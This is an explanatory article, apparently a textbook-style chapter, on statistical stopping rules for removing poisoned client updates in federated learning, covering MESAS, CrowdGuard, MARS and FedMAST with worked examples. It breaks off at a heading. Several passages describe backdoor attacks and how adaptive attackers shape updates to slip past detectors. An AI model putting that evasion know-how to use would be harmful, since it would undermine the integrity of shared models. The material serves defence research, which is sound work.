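# Stopping rules for iterative removal of poisoned clients in federated learning

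## Federated learning, poisoned updates and why removal is repeated

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. A central server sends the current model to participants called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back the result, and the server averages the results. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit ratings for small firms at WeBank.

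Since the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check whether a client trained honestly. Some clients may send poisoned updates, which damage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Some defences search the incoming updates for signs of an attack, remove a suspicious group, and then search the rest. Each iteration of this loop is called a pass, and the stopping rule determines when the server ends the loop and averages the remaining updates.

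### One training round

At the start of training round $r$ the server picks $n$ clients and sends them the global model $G^r$, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Client $i$ trains on its own data and ends up with a local model $L_i^{r+1}$. It returns the client update, the difference $U_i^r = L_i^{r+1} - G^r$. The server then computes the next global model by federated averaging:

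$$G^{r+1} = G^r + \delta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i^r$$

Here $\delta$ is the server's learning rate. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, set it to 1, so the new model is the old one plus the mean of the updates. Their main experiment uses a standard image classifier with about eleven million parameters and 20 clients with 2,560 small photographs each. Each update is therefore a list of about eleven million numbers, and the formula averages each position separately.

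Every update has the same weight, $1/n$. The original federated averaging gave more weight to clients with more data, but the server has to trust each client to report the size of its dataset. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that equal weights stop a malicious client from gaining influence by exaggerating that size.

A malicious client can send an extreme update. If 19 honest clients each return +0.10 for a single parameter and one attacker returns −10, the sum is 1.9 − 10 = −8.1 and the mean over the 20 clients is −0.405. Without the attacker, the mean would be +0.10, so the attacker has reversed the direction of the step and made it about four times as large. An attacker who can guess roughly what the others will send can also approximately choose the result. To bring the mean to −1 in this example, it would send −21.9. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through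 Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) starts from the problem that a single bad client can ruin the training of the whole shared model.

### Attacks, and the data that hide them

In untargeted poisoning, attackers try to make the model worse. A crude way to do this is to train on images with random labels. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested this with nine attackers among 20 clients. The global model's main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs it gets right, was 57.0%, compared with 63.6% when averaging only the honest updates.

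A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally except on inputs that carry a trigger, for which it gives an output chosen by the attacker. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's experiments, the trigger is a small coloured square in the corner of an image. When nine attackers poisoned 30% of their training images and the server had no defence, backdoor accuracy (the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output) reached 62.0%, compared with 1.9% when all updates were honest. Main-task accuracy was about 64% in both cases, so checking it would not have revealed the attack.

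Attacks differ in method as well as in goal. In data poisoning, the client tampers with its training examples, for instance by pasting the coloured square onto some images and changing their labels, and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, it interferes with the training or with the finished update, for instance by flipping the sign of every number or by multiplying the update by the number of clients so that the backdoor survives the averaging. Attackers often combine the two.

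Poisoned updates would be fairly easy to find if honest clients all resembled one another. They do when their data are IID (independent and identically distributed), so that every client's dataset comes from the same distribution. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's default setting, for example, each client holds 256 images from each of ten classes. Data are non-IID when the distributions differ. FEMNIST, a test dataset of handwritten characters, is non-IID because each client holds the characters of one writer. An honest client with unusual handwriting, or with no pictures of trucks, will return an unusual update. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences and found that the defences were consistently weaker against model poisoning on non-IID data than on IID data.

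### Three responses and what they cost in peacetime

A server can limit how much any one update affects the model. The most common method, norm clipping, shrinks every update that is longer than a fixed bound. With a bound of 0.2 in the example above, the attacker's −10 becomes −0.2 and the mean becomes +0.085, which is slightly low but has the correct sign. Some defences also add random noise to obscure any remaining malicious content.

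Another option is to replace the mean with a statistic that extreme values cannot pull far. One such statistic is the median, which the server takes separately for each parameter. In the example, the median is +0.10 however large a number the attacker sends. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

The third approach is to find the poisoned update, discard it, and take an ordinary mean of the other nineteen, which again gives +0.10. The server needs some way to tell which updates are poisoned, and it usually has no clean data to compare them with. Most removal defences therefore rely on the majority assumption, that more than half of the clients in a round are honest. If two groups of updates disagree, the defence suspects the smaller one. Krauß and Dmitrienko allow at most nine attackers in a round of 20 clients.

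Defences have drawbacks even when nobody attacks, which matters because most rounds in a real system may well be clean. Dao and colleagues trained a classifier on FEMNIST with various defences and no attackers. For the six detectors, they also measured the share of honest updates discarded in attack-free rounds.

| Method | Main-task accuracy, no attack | Honest updates discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.8% | none |
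| Norm clipping | 73.3% | none |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | does not apply |
| Median | 54.1% | does not apply |
| Multi-Krum | 72.5% | 0.0% |
| FLDetector | 74.1% | 5% |
| RFLBAT | 70.7% | 7.7% |
| DeepSight | 73.7% | 25.6% |
| FLAME | 72.6% | 39.3% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 61.3% | 99.1% |

The median's loss of about twenty points is real. The writers' data differ, so taking the middle value at each position discards much of what the less typical clients have learned. The smaller gaps are less reliable. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, was given the number of attackers in advance in this test, so it removed nobody in a clean round. It still ended 2.3 points below plain averaging, so gaps of that size, including norm clipping's 1.5 points, probably reflect something other than removal.

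The detectors vary widely in how many false removals they make, meaning honest clients' updates that the server discards. FLAME discarded almost two honest updates in five and lost little accuracy on this task, while BackdoorIndicator discarded nearly every update and lost a lot of accuracy. In principle, removal does have one advantage over using a median. If the defence removes no clients in a clean round, the result is exactly the plain average, whereas a median alters the result in every round.

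Repeating the removal does not make it effective against poisoned updates that deviate only slightly from honest ones. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), which classifies attacks by the size of this deviation, finds that outlier detection and robust averaging are effective when it is large. Small deviations require a different type of defence.

### Why one removal may not be enough

Suppose 20 clients again send values for one parameter. Twelve are honest, with values between 0.9 and 1.1 that average 1.0. Four attackers send 2 and another four send 10. The mean of all 20 values is 3.0.

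Suppose the server sorts the values into two clusters and drops the smaller one. The gap between 2 and 10 is much larger than the gap between 1 and 2, so the four tens form one cluster and the other values form the second. Dropping the tens lowers the mean to 1.25. The four milder attackers remain because a 2 looks much like a 1 next to a 10, an effect statisticians call masking. If the server repeats the procedure on the remaining sixteen values, the twos form their own cluster, and removing them brings the mean to 1.0.

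Attackers of different kinds can defeat a defence even when none of them is extreme. *FLAME* (2021) describes groups of clients that plant different backdoors in the same round. Earlier defences split the updates into two clusters and removed the smaller one, but two backdoors plus the honest clients make at least three groups. When *FLAME* tested this case, a two-way split put all the poisoned models in the same cluster as the honest ones.

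FLAME lets the number of clusters vary, using an algorithm that can also label single updates as outliers. This kind of clustering can still fail when attackers mix methods. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested FreqFed, which uses the same clustering algorithm and keeps the largest cluster. FreqFed withstood a backdoor attack called Neurotoxin, which places its backdoor in parameters that honest clients barely change, and an untargeted attack in which clients send the honest average with its sign reversed. When half of the attackers used one attack and half used the other, the clustering failed and accuracy dropped badly. Mixtures were not worse for every defence, since Balance, another defence in the same tests, lost more accuracy to Neurotoxin alone than to the mixtures.

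*FedGuard* (2025) argues that a defence built for one type of attack weakens when malicious clients mount several types in a single round. For example, an outlier detector will catch the conspicuous updates but miss the stealthy ones.

The original argument for repeating removal is that faulty clients and weak attacks can be present together, so Muñoz-González and colleagues repeat their removal step until it finds no more bad clients. Repetition also helps because their method compares each update with the average of all updates still in the round, and on the first pass that average includes the bad updates. Once the worst are removed, the server computes a cleaner average and compares again. Krauß and Dmitrienko's defence, MESAS, also analyses the updates iteratively, as does *CrowdGuard* (2022), in which clients inspect one another's models and vote on them.

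Removing a fixed number of updates each time, as Multi-Krum nearly does, would be simpler but requires someone to supply the number. Yue and colleagues point out that the proportion of attackers can change from round to round, and that the server may know neither that proportion nor the attackers' methods. The loop therefore needs a stopping rule that doesn't depend on a preset number of removals.

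The server can stop too early or too late. If the server in the example stops after one pass, four poisoned updates go into the average. These are missed attackers, or false negatives. After the second pass, only honest clients are left, with values between 0.9 and 1.1. If the server continues, a procedure that always makes two clusters will split these clients too, and the server will discard the smaller cluster. These are false removals, or false positives.

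Removing honest clients by mistake loses their training data and can also leave attackers in the majority. With eleven honest clients and nine attackers, three false removals leave eight honest clients and nine attackers. A rule that drops the smaller group, on the assumption that most clients are honest, may then drop the honest clients.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and significance level

MESAS and CrowdGuard both use significance tests to decide whether the updates still show signs of an attack. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which describes how the data would be distributed if nothing unusual were happening. In MESAS, the server takes one measurement from each update, finds the median, and calculates how far each value lies from it. The null hypothesis is that the distances for values above the median and for values below it come from the same distribution, as expected if honest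 clients' values scatter evenly around the median.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as lopsided as the data the server actually has. A simpler test than the ones in MESAS shows the idea. Of 20 values, ten lie above the median and ten below. Suppose that the five largest distances all fall on the same side. If chance alone decided which ten distances belong to the values above, the probability of this would be

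$$2 \cdot \binom{10}{5} \Big/ \binom{20}{5} = \frac{504}{15504} \approx 0.03$$

The significance level is a cutoff that the operator chooses beforehand. A p-value below it counts as evidence of an attack, and the loop continues. The lopsided result above would count at a level of 0.05 but not at 0.01. At 0.01, the server would stop unless another test gave a p-value below that level. Krauß and Dmitrienko use "significance level" as another name for the p-value, which can confuse newcomers because the p-value is calculated from the data, not chosen by the operator.

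Neither number is the probability that an attacker is present, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean an attack is 97% likely. Honest clients with odd data can make the two lists differ, and an attacker who imitates the honest pattern closely enough will leave the p-value high.

Choosing a significance level means trading false alarms against missed attacks. In a round with no poisoned updates, a single test at 0.05 gives a false alarm about one time in twenty, and the loop removes honest updates. At 0.001 false alarms are rare, but the loop can stop before it has removed weaker attacks. Krauß and Dmitrienko call this choice the major limitation of MESAS. In their experiments, the right level depended on how the data were distributed across clients, and a new task may need a different level.

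## What the server measures and which attacks it reveals

A significance test needs one number per client, but a client update for an image classifier can contain eleven million. The server therefore has to reduce each update to a few summary figures before testing, and an attack that leaves those figures looking normal will pass every test. MESAS computes its figures from the model's parameters, while CrowdGuard uses the way the model responds to data.

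### Six measurements of the parameters

Krauß and Dmitrienko take six measurements of every local model. In the formulas below, $L_i$, $G$ and $U_i$ are the local model, the global model and the update, as before, but without the round numbers. The number of parameters is $d$, the index $j$ refers to a single parameter, and $\bar L_i$ is the mean of the parameters in $L_i$.

$$\mathrm{COS}_i = 1-\frac{L_i\cdot G}{\|L_i\|\,\|G\|} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{EUCL}_i=\|U_i\|$$

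$$\mathrm{COUNT}_i = \text{number of } j \text{ with } U_{i,j}>0 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{VAR}_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\left(L_{i,j}-\bar L_i\right)^2$$

$$\mathrm{MIN}_i=\min_{U_{i,j}\neq 0}|U_{i,j}| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MAX}_i=\max_j|U_{i,j}|$$

EUCL, the Euclidean distance, is the length of the update and reveals updates that move the model unusually far. COS, the cosine distance, is zero when the local and global models point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. COUNT is the number of parameters that training increased. VAR is the spread of the local model's parameters, which Krauß and Dmitrienko treat as a rough sign of whether the model works differently from the others. MIN and MAX are the smallest and largest changes to any single parameter, and MIN ignores parameters that training did not change.

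A toy model with four parameters shows why two or three of these would not be enough. Let the global model be (1, 1, −1, −1), and suppose four clients return the following updates.

| Update | COS | EUCL | COUNT | VAR | MIN | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | 0.11 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | 0.11 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
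| D: +0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A server that measured only distance and angle could not tell these updates apart, even though A and B are exact opposites. COUNT distinguishes A from B, VAR distinguishes both from C, and MAX distinguishes D, which concentrates the same total change in two parameters.

COS depends on the angle between the local and global models, which usually changes when an attacker multiplies an update to give it more weight. The angle between two updates would stay the same, because multiplying an update doesn't change its direction. For example, doubling update A raises EUCL from 1 to 2 and COS from 0.11 to 0.29.

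MAX also detects isolated extreme values that VAR can miss. Krauß and Dmitrienko write that a few extreme values do not affect the variance, which is nearly true for a very long list of numbers but false for a short one. If one parameter out of eleven million moves from 0 to 1, the variance rises by less than a ten-millionth, while MAX rises to 1.

The server takes each measurement for the whole model and for each layer, or stage of processing, in the network. Simple backdoors are in the last few layers, where a large change can have little effect on the whole-model measurement. The classifier in these experiments has eleven million parameters, of which about 5,000 are in the last layer. If an attack increased all 5,000 instead of the usual half or so, COUNT would double for that layer but rise by only about 0.05% for the whole model.

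Measuring only the last layer is no better, because an attacker can put the backdoor in other layers. FoolsGold, a defence that compares the clients' last layers, removed every poisoned update in the basic pixel-trigger test. When the attackers kept their last layers similar to honest clients' and poisoned more of their data, backdoor accuracy under FoolsGold reached 63.5%. MESAS held it to 1.95% against a similar attack, but also removed one honest client's update. MESAS's measurements and tests took 24 seconds for a round of 20 clients, compared with 0.12 seconds for plain averaging.

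### What MESAS caught

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS against six backdoors and three untargeted attacks. Each test covers a single training round in their usual setting, where nine of the 20 clients are attackers and the data is IID. They use a ResNet-18 classifier and CIFAR-10 photographs, and the global model has already trained for 50 rounds without an attack.

The table gives backdoor accuracy after the round. The last column is inferred from the published error rates and accuracies because the paper uses "false positive" and "false negative" inconsistently.

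| Backdoor | What triggers it | No defence | MESAS | Honest updates removed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel trigger | A coloured square in the corner | 42.9% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Clean-label | The same square, learned from correctly labelled images | 38.9% | 3.7% | 9 |
| Semantic | A car in front of a striped background | 60.0% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Edge case | Aeroplanes of one particular airline | 6.6% | 2.6% | 2 |
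| Label flip | Any image of one class | 49.2% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Pervasive | Faint noise across the whole image | 3.6% | 0.1% | 5 |

MESAS removed all nine poisoned updates in every one of these tests and in the tests of untargeted attacks. When attackers trained on random labels, MESAS classified 19 of the 20 clients correctly, removing one honest update, and raised main-task accuracy from 57.0% to 62.9%. When attackers reversed the sign of every parameter, accuracy without a defence fell to 10%, equivalent to guessing among ten classes. MESAS classified all 20 clients correctly and restored accuracy to 63.6%. It also made no mistakes against attackers who added random noise to their models, though that attack lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point without a defence.

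Krauß and Dmitrienko report that COS and EUCL revealed the clean-label backdoor and that MAX revealed the semantic one. The label flip appeared as extreme changes in the last layer, but the paper does not specify which measurement detected these changes. It gives no breakdown for the other attacks, noting only that most backdoors appear first in COS, EUCL, MIN or MAX.

These results are good evidence that the six measurements can separate poisoned updates from honest ones, but weaker evidence that MESAS protects a model from attacks that would otherwise succeed. Krauß and Dmitrienko count a backdoor as effective at around 60% accuracy, and only the semantic backdoor reached that level without a defence. Its reported accuracies are all multiples of 20%, so the set of triggered test images was probably tiny. The best evidence of protection comes from the stronger pixel trigger, with 30% of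 the attackers' images poisoned, where MESAS cut backdoor accuracy from 62.0% to 1.95%.

In the clean-label test, MESAS nearly failed in a different way, discarding nine of the eleven honest updates along with all the poisoned ones. The new global model was therefore an average of only two clients' updates. Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute this to one unusual honest client in a round where almost half the clients were attackers. Main-task accuracy was still 62.2%, about 1.5 percentage points below what all eleven honest clients would have produced. The loss might have been larger if the clients had held different kinds of data.

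A removal defence whose measurement does not reveal the attack can do more harm than plain averaging, because every honest update it discards gives the attackers a larger share of the average. Multi-Krum relies on the Euclidean distances between models, and FLAME on the angles between them. Neither quantity exposed the pixel trigger, and backdoor accuracy was 79.2% with FLAME and 83.1% with Multi-Krum, compared with 42.9% with no defence. A simple clustering of the angles between updates kept all nine poisoned updates and discarded nine of the eleven honest ones, and backdoor accuracy reached 74.6%.

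### Attackers who know the measurements

The attackers described so far mostly ignore the defence. An adaptive attacker knows what the server measures and shapes the poisoned update to look normal, which is fairly easy when there is only one measurement. Krauß and Dmitrienko built such an attacker and report that it evaded all nine other defences they tested. Backdoor accuracy reached 89.9% against Krum, which keeps only the model closest to its neighbours, and 74.7% against FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server trains on its own small, clean dataset. In a comparable test, MESAS removed all the poisoned updates, and EUCL and MIN were among the measurements that revealed them.

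MESAS uses several linked measurements because disguising one tends to disturb another. An attacker who shortens an update to make EUCL look normal will usually change COS. Even if COS matches, the model may have moved in an unusual direction at a normal angle, as in the toy example, and COUNT can reveal that. Hiding the backdoor in the spread of the parameters affects VAR, and correcting VAR with a few extreme values affects MAX. The attacker has to satisfy all these constraints in every layer and in the whole model while keeping the backdoor working.

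Three of the measurements, COUNT, MIN and MAX, are also hard for an attacker to train against. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces an error score. COUNT gives training no such direction because it does not respond to small adjustments. It counts each increased parameter as one, however large the increase. MIN and MAX each depend on a single parameter at any moment, and once training corrects that one, another takes its place.

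When Krauß and Dmitrienko tried to defeat their own defence, they matched COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX at the same time, but VAR and COUNT then revealed the attack. In a few experiments they also matched VAR, but main-task accuracy dropped sharply. They never matched COUNT in addition to the other five. Their failure does not prove that such an attack is impossible, and they acknowledge that better methods for pursuing several goals at once might succeed. *AutoAdapt* (2024) later found that attackers can automate adaptation to several metrics at once.

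### Measuring what the model does

Parameters are only an indirect guide to a model's behaviour. Running each model on data would be a more direct check, but the server has no data, and the clients who do should not see one another's models. An attacker could use another client's model to infer facts about that client's training data.

*CrowdGuard* gets around this with secure hardware. Many processors can set up an enclave, a sealed area of memory that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. Each client gives its data to an enclave on its own machine. The server, which also runs inside an enclave, sends all the local models, encrypted, to the client enclaves. Each client enclave runs the models on that client's data and outputs only a list of votes.

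The votes depend on the hidden layers, the stages between a network's input and its final answer. Checking the final answers to ordinary inputs reveals little about a backdoor. BaFFLe, an earlier defence whose clients check only those answers, left backdoor accuracy at 80% in a comparison where CrowdGuard reduced it to zero. But to make the network produce a different answer when the trigger appears, the attacker has to change some neurons in the hidden layers. The CrowdGuard paper argues that this leaves traces there even on ordinary images, so the honest clients need no examples of the trigger.

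The measurement starts from distances. For a given input and layer, let $D_m$ be the distance between the layer's output in local model $m$ and its output in the global model. The validating client $v$ trusts its own model, so it uses that model's distance $D_v$ as a yardstick:

$$h_m = \pm\left(\frac{D_m}{D_v}-1\right)^2$$

The sign is positive if the ratio is above 1 and negative if it is below. A model scores 0.01 if its output has moved 10% further than that of the client's own model, and 1 if it has moved twice as far. Squaring therefore reduces the weight of the small differences that are normal between honest clients. The client averages the scores separately for each class of image, since images of the same class pass through the network in similar ways. It repeats the calculation with Euclidean and cosine distances.

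Each model now has a table of scores covering each layer and class. The enclave reduces each table to one number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. The significance tests use these numbers, and the client then votes to accept or reject each model.

The enclaves keep the models confidential, but a malicious client can still produce whatever votes it likes by feeding its enclave doctored data. Counting votes in the ordinary way would therefore be risky. For example, if there are eleven honest clients and nine attackers, and the attackers all vote for a poisoned model, that model wins eleven to nine if just two honest clients mistakenly vote for it.

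CrowdGuard's server instead treats each client's complete list of votes as a unit. It sorts the lists into two clusters and discards the smaller one, which should contain most of the dishonest lists. It then adopts the most common list in the larger cluster. In the example, the nine honest clients who made no mistakes would outvote the two who did. This method again depends on the majority assumption.

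CrowdGuard's reported results are close to perfect. In the main test, nine of 20 clients planted a semantic backdoor, and most honest clients held images of different classes. Backdoor accuracy was 80% without a defence and zero with CrowdGuard, which removed every poisoned model and no honest ones. It also made no errors against pixel-trigger backdoors, label-swap backdoors or two untargeted attacks. The one exception was the first round of training from random parameters, when CrowdGuard accepted all the models, including the poisoned ones. The model did not learn the backdoor, however, and CrowdGuard caught every attacker from the next round on.

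Adaptive attackers face a different obstacle here because the measurement depends on data they do not have. CrowdGuard withstood attackers who trained an honest model themselves and imitated its hidden-layer outputs. Its main drawback is that every client has to receive and run every other client's model, so a round with 20 clients involves about 400 evaluations, and one with 100 clients about 10,000. Evaluating 20 models took each client 29.5 seconds inside an enclave. This workload may be acceptable for a few hospitals with powerful machines, the kind of setting CrowdGuard was designed for, but it would be much harder for thousands of phones to handle.

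### What the newer detectors measure

Attackers have since become better at imitating honest updates. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 3DFed, a 2023 attack in which attackers infer whether the server has accepted their poisoned updates and adjust accordingly. It compared four attackers with 16 honest clients. The poisoned updates were no longer than the honest ones and sometimes shorter. Their cosine similarity to one another, on a scale from −1 to 1, was about −0.08, while the similarity between pairs of honest clients ranged from −0.54 to 0.77. A server looking for updates that are too long, too different or too alike would have suspected the honest clients first.

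MARS tries to measure something closer to the backdoor itself. The ideal would be to find out how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger appears, a quantity that Wan and colleagues call backdoor energy. The server has neither the trigger nor the data, so it works from an upper limit on the energy of neuron $k$ in layer $l$:

$$\mathrm{BE}_k^{(l)} \;\le\; \big\|f_k^{(l)}\big\|_{\mathrm{Lip}} \;\cdot\; \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\big\|f^{(i)}\big\|_{\mathrm{Lip}} \;\cdot\; \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\delta(x)\|$$

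Here $x$ is an input, $\delta(x)$ is $x$ with the trigger added, and $\|f\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$, the largest factor by which $f can magnify a change in its input. If a neuron has a constant of 3, changing its input by 0.1 changes its output by at most 0.3. Neurons in the same layer differ only in the Lipschitz constant, which the server can calculate from the parameters alone, so MARS uses it as its estimate.

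The other factors cancel only between neurons in the same layer of the same model, but MARS then compares different models. The evidence for the shortcut is therefore mainly experimental.

MARS takes the top 5% of energy values from every layer of each model and compares models by the distribution of these values, since a backdoor may sit in different neurons in different clients. It then splits the models into two clusters and removes the one with more energy, unless the clusters are similar enough to keep both. On CIFAR-10, 3DFed's backdoor worked on 96.8% of triggered images under plain averaging. Multi-Krum discarded a quarter of the honest updates and none of the poisoned ones. MARS found every attacker, removed no honest clients, and cut the backdoor's success rate to 9.9%, about the same as in a run with no attackers.

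Wan and colleagues also tested attackers who train their models to have low backdoor energy. Mild versions of this attack failed, but stronger ones pushed the energy below that of honest models, so MARS accepted the poisoned cluster and rejected nearly all the honest clients. The backdoor worked every time, and main-task accuracy fell to 10%. The measurement still separated the two groups well, but MARS mislabeled them. Keeping the larger cluster instead solved the problem in these tests, but it gave up an advantage of the original rule, which had worked even when 95% of the clients were attackers.

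Other recent detectors also use the client's own past updates. *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) measures the similarity between the clients' last-layer updates, on the theory that attackers share a goal and so resemble one another more than honest clients do. It also compares each client's update with a running average of that client's previous ones. A client that poisons its data only every third round, as the attackers do in most of these experiments, should look inconsistent on this second measure.

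When attackers made up 30% of the clients, the backdoor worked on 4.1% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 77.5% under plain averaging. It is hard to attribute this to the measurements, because STAR-FL also reverses the learning rate for parameters on which the remaining clients disagree. In tests with 10% attackers, that step alone limited the backdoor's success rate to 4.7%, and the two measurements without it limited the rate to 4.2%. The theory about similar attackers conflicts with what Wan and colleagues found for 3DFed, which Tabassum and Wu did not test.

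FedMAST, introduced in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026), uses the most measurements. It computes 22 features of each update, including its length, its direction, and how the change is distributed across the layers. It rescales each feature by the typical spread among the clients in the round, so that a value of 3 means the same for every feature. It also scores some pairs of features $a$ and $b$ jointly, as $\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$, where $z$ is the rescaled value. An update with a value of 2.5 on both features scores about 3.5, which is higher than the score of an update with 3 on one feature and 0 on the other. MESAS's linked measurements use the same idea, but FedMAST makes the link part of the score.

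Six more features measure how concentrated a layer's update is. The server treats the update as a matrix and calculates what share of the total change lies along its strongest direction. This share may shift only slightly in a single round, so FedMAST adds up each client's shifts over time, keeping track of whether they go up or down.

Subramanian and colleagues recorded which kinds of evidence flagged each attack, and their results are the best argument for measuring several kinds. Against 3DFed, the single-round features and the comparison with past accepted updates flagged every poisoned update, while the accumulated shifts flagged none. Against LGA, an attack that aligns its updates with honest ones layer by layer, the accumulated shifts flagged 89%, and no other kind of evidence flagged more than 1.8%. Without the accumulated shifts, FedMAST's detection rate for LGA updates fell from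 99.7% to 29.6%. It caught only 34.6% when it used the same six features one round at a time, without their direction.

FedMAST held the average success rate of six backdoor attacks to about 1.5%, but it rejected 4% to 24% of honest updates. It also withstood an adaptive attack that its designers built to suppress many of the features. They did not test attacks aimed directly at the accumulated shifts. Most of the experiments also gave the server a record of 50 earlier attack-free rounds, which a real system may not have.

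The result on 3DFed qualifies the pessimism in *MARS*, because a larger set of parameter measurements can expose that attack even if length and similarity do not. It is unknown whether MESAS's six measurements would be enough, since none of these three papers includes MESAS or CrowdGuard in its comparisons.

### Several attacks in the same round

Each of the nine MESAS tests uses one type of attack, so they don't cover mixed attacks, the main case for repeating the removal step. *CrowdGuard* provides more direct evidence from three tests. In the first, every attacker planted two backdoors with different triggers. In the second, half of the attackers planted one backdoor and half planted the other. In the third, two groups of attackers poisoned 10% and 30% of their data. CrowdGuard removed all the poisoned models and no honest ones in all three tests. Tabassum and Wu combined two backdoor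 methods, one that magnifies the update and one that divides the trigger among several attackers. The combined backdoor worked on 4.3% of CIFAR-10 images, about the same as either method alone.

*FedGuard* reports the most extreme mixture, with seven types of attack in every round and 90% of the clients malicious, and it outperformed the existing defences it was compared with. A defence that relies on most clients being honest could not be expected to work under those conditions. FedGuard instead gives the server some clean data, and every client has to include a small set of examples from the server in its training. The server then checks how confident each returned model is about those examples, because poisoning tends to lower a model's confidence in data it has trained on.

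The server compares the confidence of each client's model with that of a reference model it has trained. It calculates the average squared difference across all classes and the average difference for the correct class, then passes both figures to a classifier that labels the client honest or malicious. The server prepares this classifier before federated training begins, using models it has poisoned with known attacks. The classifier's performance against attacks unlike these is harder to predict.

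## One pass of the loop: test, cluster, remove

Each metric gives the server one number per client. The server then has to decide whether these numbers show an attack and, if they do, which clients to remove. MESAS uses statistical tests for the first decision and a clustering algorithm for the second, then repeats both on the remaining clients.

This example uses an invented round with 20 clients. Eleven are honest, and their values on some measurement, such as update length, run from 0.95 to 1.05 in steps of 0.01. Six attackers have values from 1.60 to 1.65, also in steps of 0.01. Three cruder attackers have values of 3.00, 3.02 and 3.04. The server has the 20 values but no information about which clients are honest. The significance level is 0.001, which Krauß and Dmitrienko use when every client has more images of some classes than of others and the imbalance is similar across clients.

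### From twenty values to two lists

The server first finds the median of the 20 values, which is 1.045, halfway between the tenth (1.04) and the eleventh (1.05). Krauß and Dmitrienko treat the median as an honest value because they assume that most clients are honest. If that assumption holds, the attackers are too few to push the median outside the range of honest values, but they can still push it to the edge. Here the middle of the honest values is 1.00, and nine attackers on the same side have moved the median almost to the top of the honest range.

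Next, the server measures how far each value lies from the median and keeps the two sides apart.

- Below the median are ten honest clients, at distances 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.095.
- Above it are one honest client at 0.005, the six milder attackers at 0.555 to 0.605, and the three crude ones at 1.955, 1.975 and 1.995.

When the number of clients is odd, one client is the median and goes into neither list. (Krauß and Dmitrienko write at one point that the mean separates the lists, but the rest of their description uses the median.)

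MESAS compares the two lists with three significance tests, then runs a fourth check on the original values. A single positive result triggers a removal.

### The four checks

The t-test compares the means of the two lists. It divides the difference between the means by the amount of difference that chance would typically produce, given how much the values vary within each list. Writing $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the means above and below the median, and $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ for the variances,

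$$t=\frac{\bar a-\bar b}{\sqrt{(s_a^2+s_b^2)/10}}=\frac{0.941-0.050}{0.233}\approx 3.83$$

For two lists of ten, a $t$ of 3.83 gives a p-value of about 0.0012. This is just above the 0.001 significance level, even though the average distance above the median is almost 19 times the average distance below it.

Two lists can have the same mean even if one is much more spread out, so MESAS also compares their variances with Levene's test. The test replaces each entry with its distance from the centre of its own list, then compares the averages of these distances. Levene's original 1960 version used the mean as the centre. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses the median by default, which its documentation recommends for skewed data.

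In the example, the p-value is about 0.00003 when the test is centred on the mean and about 0.04 when it is centred on the median, so the two differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The list above the median has a mean of 0.941, and all ten of its entries are at least 0.33 away from that mean, whereas the list below is tight. The upper list's own median is 0.590, and six of its entries lie within 0.04 of it. Measured from the median, the spread comes from only four clients, which is much weaker evidence that the list as a whole is more scattered.

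The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distributions. For any distance $x$, the server can work out what share of each list is no larger than $x$. The test statistic $D$ is the biggest gap between those two shares at any $x$. All ten distances below the median are at most 0.095, but only one of the ten above it is, so $D = 1.0 - 0.1 = 0.9$. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 distances into two lists of ten, and 40 of them give a $D$ of 0.9 or more. If chance alone had divided the distances, the probability of such a gap would therefore be

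$$\frac{40}{184756}\approx 0.0002$$

This is below 0.001, so the server has its evidence of an attack.

The fourth check uses the original values instead of the two lists and flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Krauß and Dmitrienko add it because a few extreme values may not affect the other tests much. In the example it flags nothing. The mean of the 20 values is 1.49 and the standard deviation is 0.70, so the upper limit is 3.59, well above 3.04. This is masking again, because the crude attackers' own values have raised the limit meant to detect them.

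With 20 clients, two attackers who send the same value can't be more than three standard deviations from the mean, however extreme that value is. If 18 clients have the value 0 and two have 1,000, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 300, so the attackers are exactly three standard deviations away. The check works best against a lone attacker, or one whose value is much more extreme than the other attackers' values.

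### Choosing which updates to remove

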